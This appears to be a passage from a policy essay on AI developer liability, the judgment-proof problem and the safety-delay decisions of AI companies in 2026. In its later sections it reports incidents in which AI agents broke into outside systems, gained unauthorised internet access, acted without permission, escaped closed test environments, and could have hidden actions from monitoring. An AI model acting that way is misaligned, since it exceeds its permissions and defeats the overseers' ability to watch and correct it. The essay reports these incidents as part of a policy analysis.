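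Lawsuits might also fail to make products safer. The DT Next editorial credits them with forcing makers of cars, planes and tobacco to change, but Polinsky and Shavell doubted that they add much when customers and regulators already watch a product closely. AI customers have little reason to watch for harm to strangers, and regulators do not yet inspect AI models as they inspect aircraft, so liability has more to add for AI than for closely watched products.

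### When the damage exceeds the value of the firm

If a developer worth $800 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it would lose at most $800 billion, so it weighs only 16% of the damage when it decides how careful to be. This is the judgment-proof problem, and strict liability doesn't solve it.

If such an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $800 million. The developer would therefore reject a safety programme that removed the risk for $2 billion a year, although society would gain $3 billion a year from it. On the earlier cost curve, where prevention spending grows with the square root of D, a firm that takes into account 16% of the harm spends 40% of the best amount for society and runs two and a half times the best level of risk. A developer worth $1.75 trillion would take into account 35% of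 the harm and spend about 59% of the best amount.

Victims could recover much less than the company's market value, because most of that value reflects expected future profits, which might disappear after a disaster. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June would cover less than 3% of $5 trillion. Smaller companies can run out of money much sooner. Character.AI, which a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

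Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers can pay. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that a 1957 US law limits the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to the most insurance it can obtain, which speeds up compensation but leaves any damage above the limit uncovered.

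Below that ceiling, liability can make a developer pay for all the harm it does to outsiders, which reputation doesn't. Suppose an accident at the $800 billion developer did $40 billion of harm to outsiders and cost it 1% of its value in lost trust. The developer would lose $8 billion, a fifth of the harm. If courts also made it pay full compensation, it would lose $48 billion. Anthropic's copyright settlement is a small real example, since the copyright holders could make the company pay without being its customers.

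Lawsuits can also make reputation a stronger incentive for safety, because courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, and customers may then learn that it ignored a warning. However, the threat of negligence claims may discourage staff from recording problems or sharing them with rivals, two practices that helped make flying safer. Strict liability reduces this effect because victims don't have to prove fault, so they don't need the documents to do so.

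If customers would abandon a developer after a $5 trillion disaster even without a court judgment, the developer already stands to lose everything, so the threat of larger damages would not make it more careful. Penalties for smaller accidents still could, as long as the company can afford to pay them.

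## Whether AI developers delay launches when rivals do not

A developer risks losing customers to its rivals if it delays a model and they do not. If it delays anyway, it must have a stronger reason, such as fear of an accident or a lawsuit, or a belief that waiting is right. The leading developers have written down when they would delay a launch, and several of them delayed launches in 2026.

### What the developers promised

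Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety measures fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and it did not make this promise depend on what other developers did.

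Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would "set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now recommends precautions for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

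Three commitments that depend on competitors took the old promise's place:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as safety requires, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
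- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut testing should be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the decision.

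The two commitments to delay also apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The policy's doubling threshold instead covers progress across all abilities, compared with the fastest rate before AI contributed much to the research.

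A conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one. In the earlier payoff table, if a firm promises to finish its tests whatever happens, its rival earns $5 billion by finishing its own tests and $7 billion by skipping them, so the rival skips. If the firm promises to finish only if its rival does, the rival earns $5 billion by finishing and $4 billion by skipping, so it finishes.

This works only if each firm can see whether the other has kept its word. Anthropic's second commitment also requires evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If there were four such competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only about 41%.

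Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had helped create the race by resisting regulation for years instead of asking governments to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

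When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

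OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could therefore meet that condition even if the adjustment made smaller disasters more likely.

The clause may no longer apply. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework after the Hugging Face breach. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* ("I really hope Google crushes them", 2026) reports that OpenAI published a new framework on 18 November, covering a model's whole life.

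### What they delayed in 2026

The table lists the main delays up to the start of December. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks well.

| Date | Developer | What it delayed | How long | Stated reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Until early September | Possibly critical hacking ability | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
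| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability and some riskier training | Several weeks | Better alignment and security | OpenAI began releasing Astra |
| 15 September (reported) | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Not given | Safety and security | OpenAI and Anthropic released new models |
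| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Unauthorised behaviour | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard | OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry |

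Anthropic described its August halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The dates of the rival launches come from 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google.

Developers sometimes held back while rivals went ahead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced its new flagship model two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August delay might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of its own model over hacking risks.

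The delays were short, however. Dario Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer led by three months, an 11-day pause would use up about an eighth of its lead, and a six-week pause almost half.

Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer risks less by slowing down if its rivals are likely to slow down for the same reason. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers slow down, although the developers had no formal agreement to do so.

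Most of the pauses affected training and testing rather than products already on sale. In November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But it had kept releasing models in the months before. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time.

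During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their closed environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

It is harder to tell whether 11 days was enough. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported more weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

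### What the delays cost

None of these delays has clearly reduced a developer's market share. But a pause in training affects sales only months later, when the next model arrives late. OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing through the summer, and the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The effect of Anthropic's delay won't be visible until well into 2027.

Both companies say safety work is expensive. OpenAI's stricter security caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring system increases the monitored models' computing use by about 20%. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, after already moving dozens.

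Anthropic may lose few sales directly by delaying a launch. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, as in the earlier example of a release two weeks sooner, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million. At a market value of about $1.3 trillion, an accident that lowered the share price by 1% would cost shareholders $13 billion. The delay would therefore pay for itself if it made such an accident six percentage points less likely.

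The greater danger is that a rival uses the six weeks to win customers who never come back. If Anthropic permanently lost 1% of its future profits that way, the cost would also be about $13 billion, more than 16 times the lost sales.

Investors did not seem worried about the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement and closed 15.9% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Taken at face value, the rise means shareholders thought the delay was worth well over $100 billion to the company.

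One day's share price is poor evidence for that. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how its shares normally moved with the market. Nolan also describes unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption, which may have impressed some investors. Others may have expected the rules that Amodei proposed the same day to protect established companies. The rise does count against the idea that shareholders always punish a developer for slowing down.

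### Why they delayed

A developer that feared losing customers would concentrate on faults they could notice. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that motive, because a business would not want an agent that acts on its systems without permission. The training pauses fit it less well, since customers never see that work. Some users were hostile to the delays. InfoQ quotes one who replied to OpenAI's proposals with "nobody cares," although people who post such replies may not be typical customers.

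**Legal exposure** would make developers delay after incidents that harmed somebody who could sue. OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed unauthorised access to outside systems or the internet. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was also bound by commitments to state attorneys general, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues cover decisions such as how quickly to restart training after a breach. A documented pause could help a company show a court that it took reasonable care. But fear of lawsuits doesn't easily explain why Anthropic delayed in November, when it said there had been no incident.

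**Government pressure** would make developers keep officials informed and announce delays when new rules seemed likely. OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra while the administration was working on a plan to vet leading models before release. Anthropic's November announcement came with proposals for federal legislation. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that calls for restrictions were growing and the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. But a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, and Amodei described Anthropic's delay as the company's own decision.

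Staff may have influenced both companies' most recent decisions more than customers did. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before its delay, and a former employee, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Researchers like these are hard to replace, so both companies had a commercial reason to listen to them.

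If developers act from **conviction**, a developer will sometimes delay without an incident, to its own disadvantage, whether or not its rivals do the same. Anthropic's November delay is the best example. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that same year, and its new policy doesn't appear to have required the delay it announced.

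But Anthropic had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier, so it could afford to wait. Some of the work also protects Anthropic's own property, so even a purely selfish company would want to do it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes isolated computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal the company's models and research secrets.

The explanations overlap, and seven cases are too few to separate them. Most of the delays followed a specific incident or warning, so they are better evidence that companies react to danger they have already seen than that they slow down in advance. Fear of losing customers explains fewer of the delays than legal exposure or staff pressure does.

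### What developers will do alone

In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Letting evaluators in does not require a developer to delay a launch, and neither company promised to slow down if its rivals did not.

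In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly better model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. UA.News quotes his explanation that only a law can "ensure widespread compliance."

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These proposals suit the collective action problem because they would bind every company at once.

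Commenters quoted by InfoQ suggested self-interested motives, saying that Anthropic wants rules that shut out new competitors and OpenAI wants a freeze before it runs out of money. The calls for regulation don't show whether the companies are sincere, because a self-interested company could ask for the same law. A unilateral delay is better evidence of sincerity, and the longest so far with a stated length is about six weeks.

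### Why safety frameworks spread

Amodei says the race to the top works through "market-like forces," and his main example is recruitment. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

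On this reading, rivals published safety frameworks after 2023 partly because they were losing good researchers to Anthropic. Amodei is well placed to see this happen, but he is also defending his company's strategy. Mowshowitz points out that candidates might praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

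Pressure from governments can also explain the spread of safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, 17 months after Anthropic. If Meta had mainly been competing for staff, it would have had little reason to wait for the governments' deadline.

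Laws have since made the pressure more direct. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match new legal requirements, citing California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for internal practices that may go further than the law, and competition or conviction could explain any that do.

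Both readings are probably partly right. Anthropic showed that a company could publish such a policy and still succeed, and governments then gave slower companies a deadline. Competition for staff best explains the early adopters and any precautions beyond what the law requires. Regulation best explains why reluctant companies followed and why their frameworks address similar topics.

Good practices have also spread to Anthropic from its rivals. According to InfoQ, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to Amodei's November essay that OpenAI had begun assessing the risks of internal training and deployment that summer. Mowshowitz argues that a developer can influence its rivals' safety practices from second place, without advancing the frontier itself.

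Weaker promises can spread in the same way. Ten months after OpenAI made its commitments depend on what competitors do, Anthropic did the same, though it cited the collective action problem rather than OpenAI's example. Even Anthropic's commitment to copy rivals' better precautions does not apply if copying them would require a delay.
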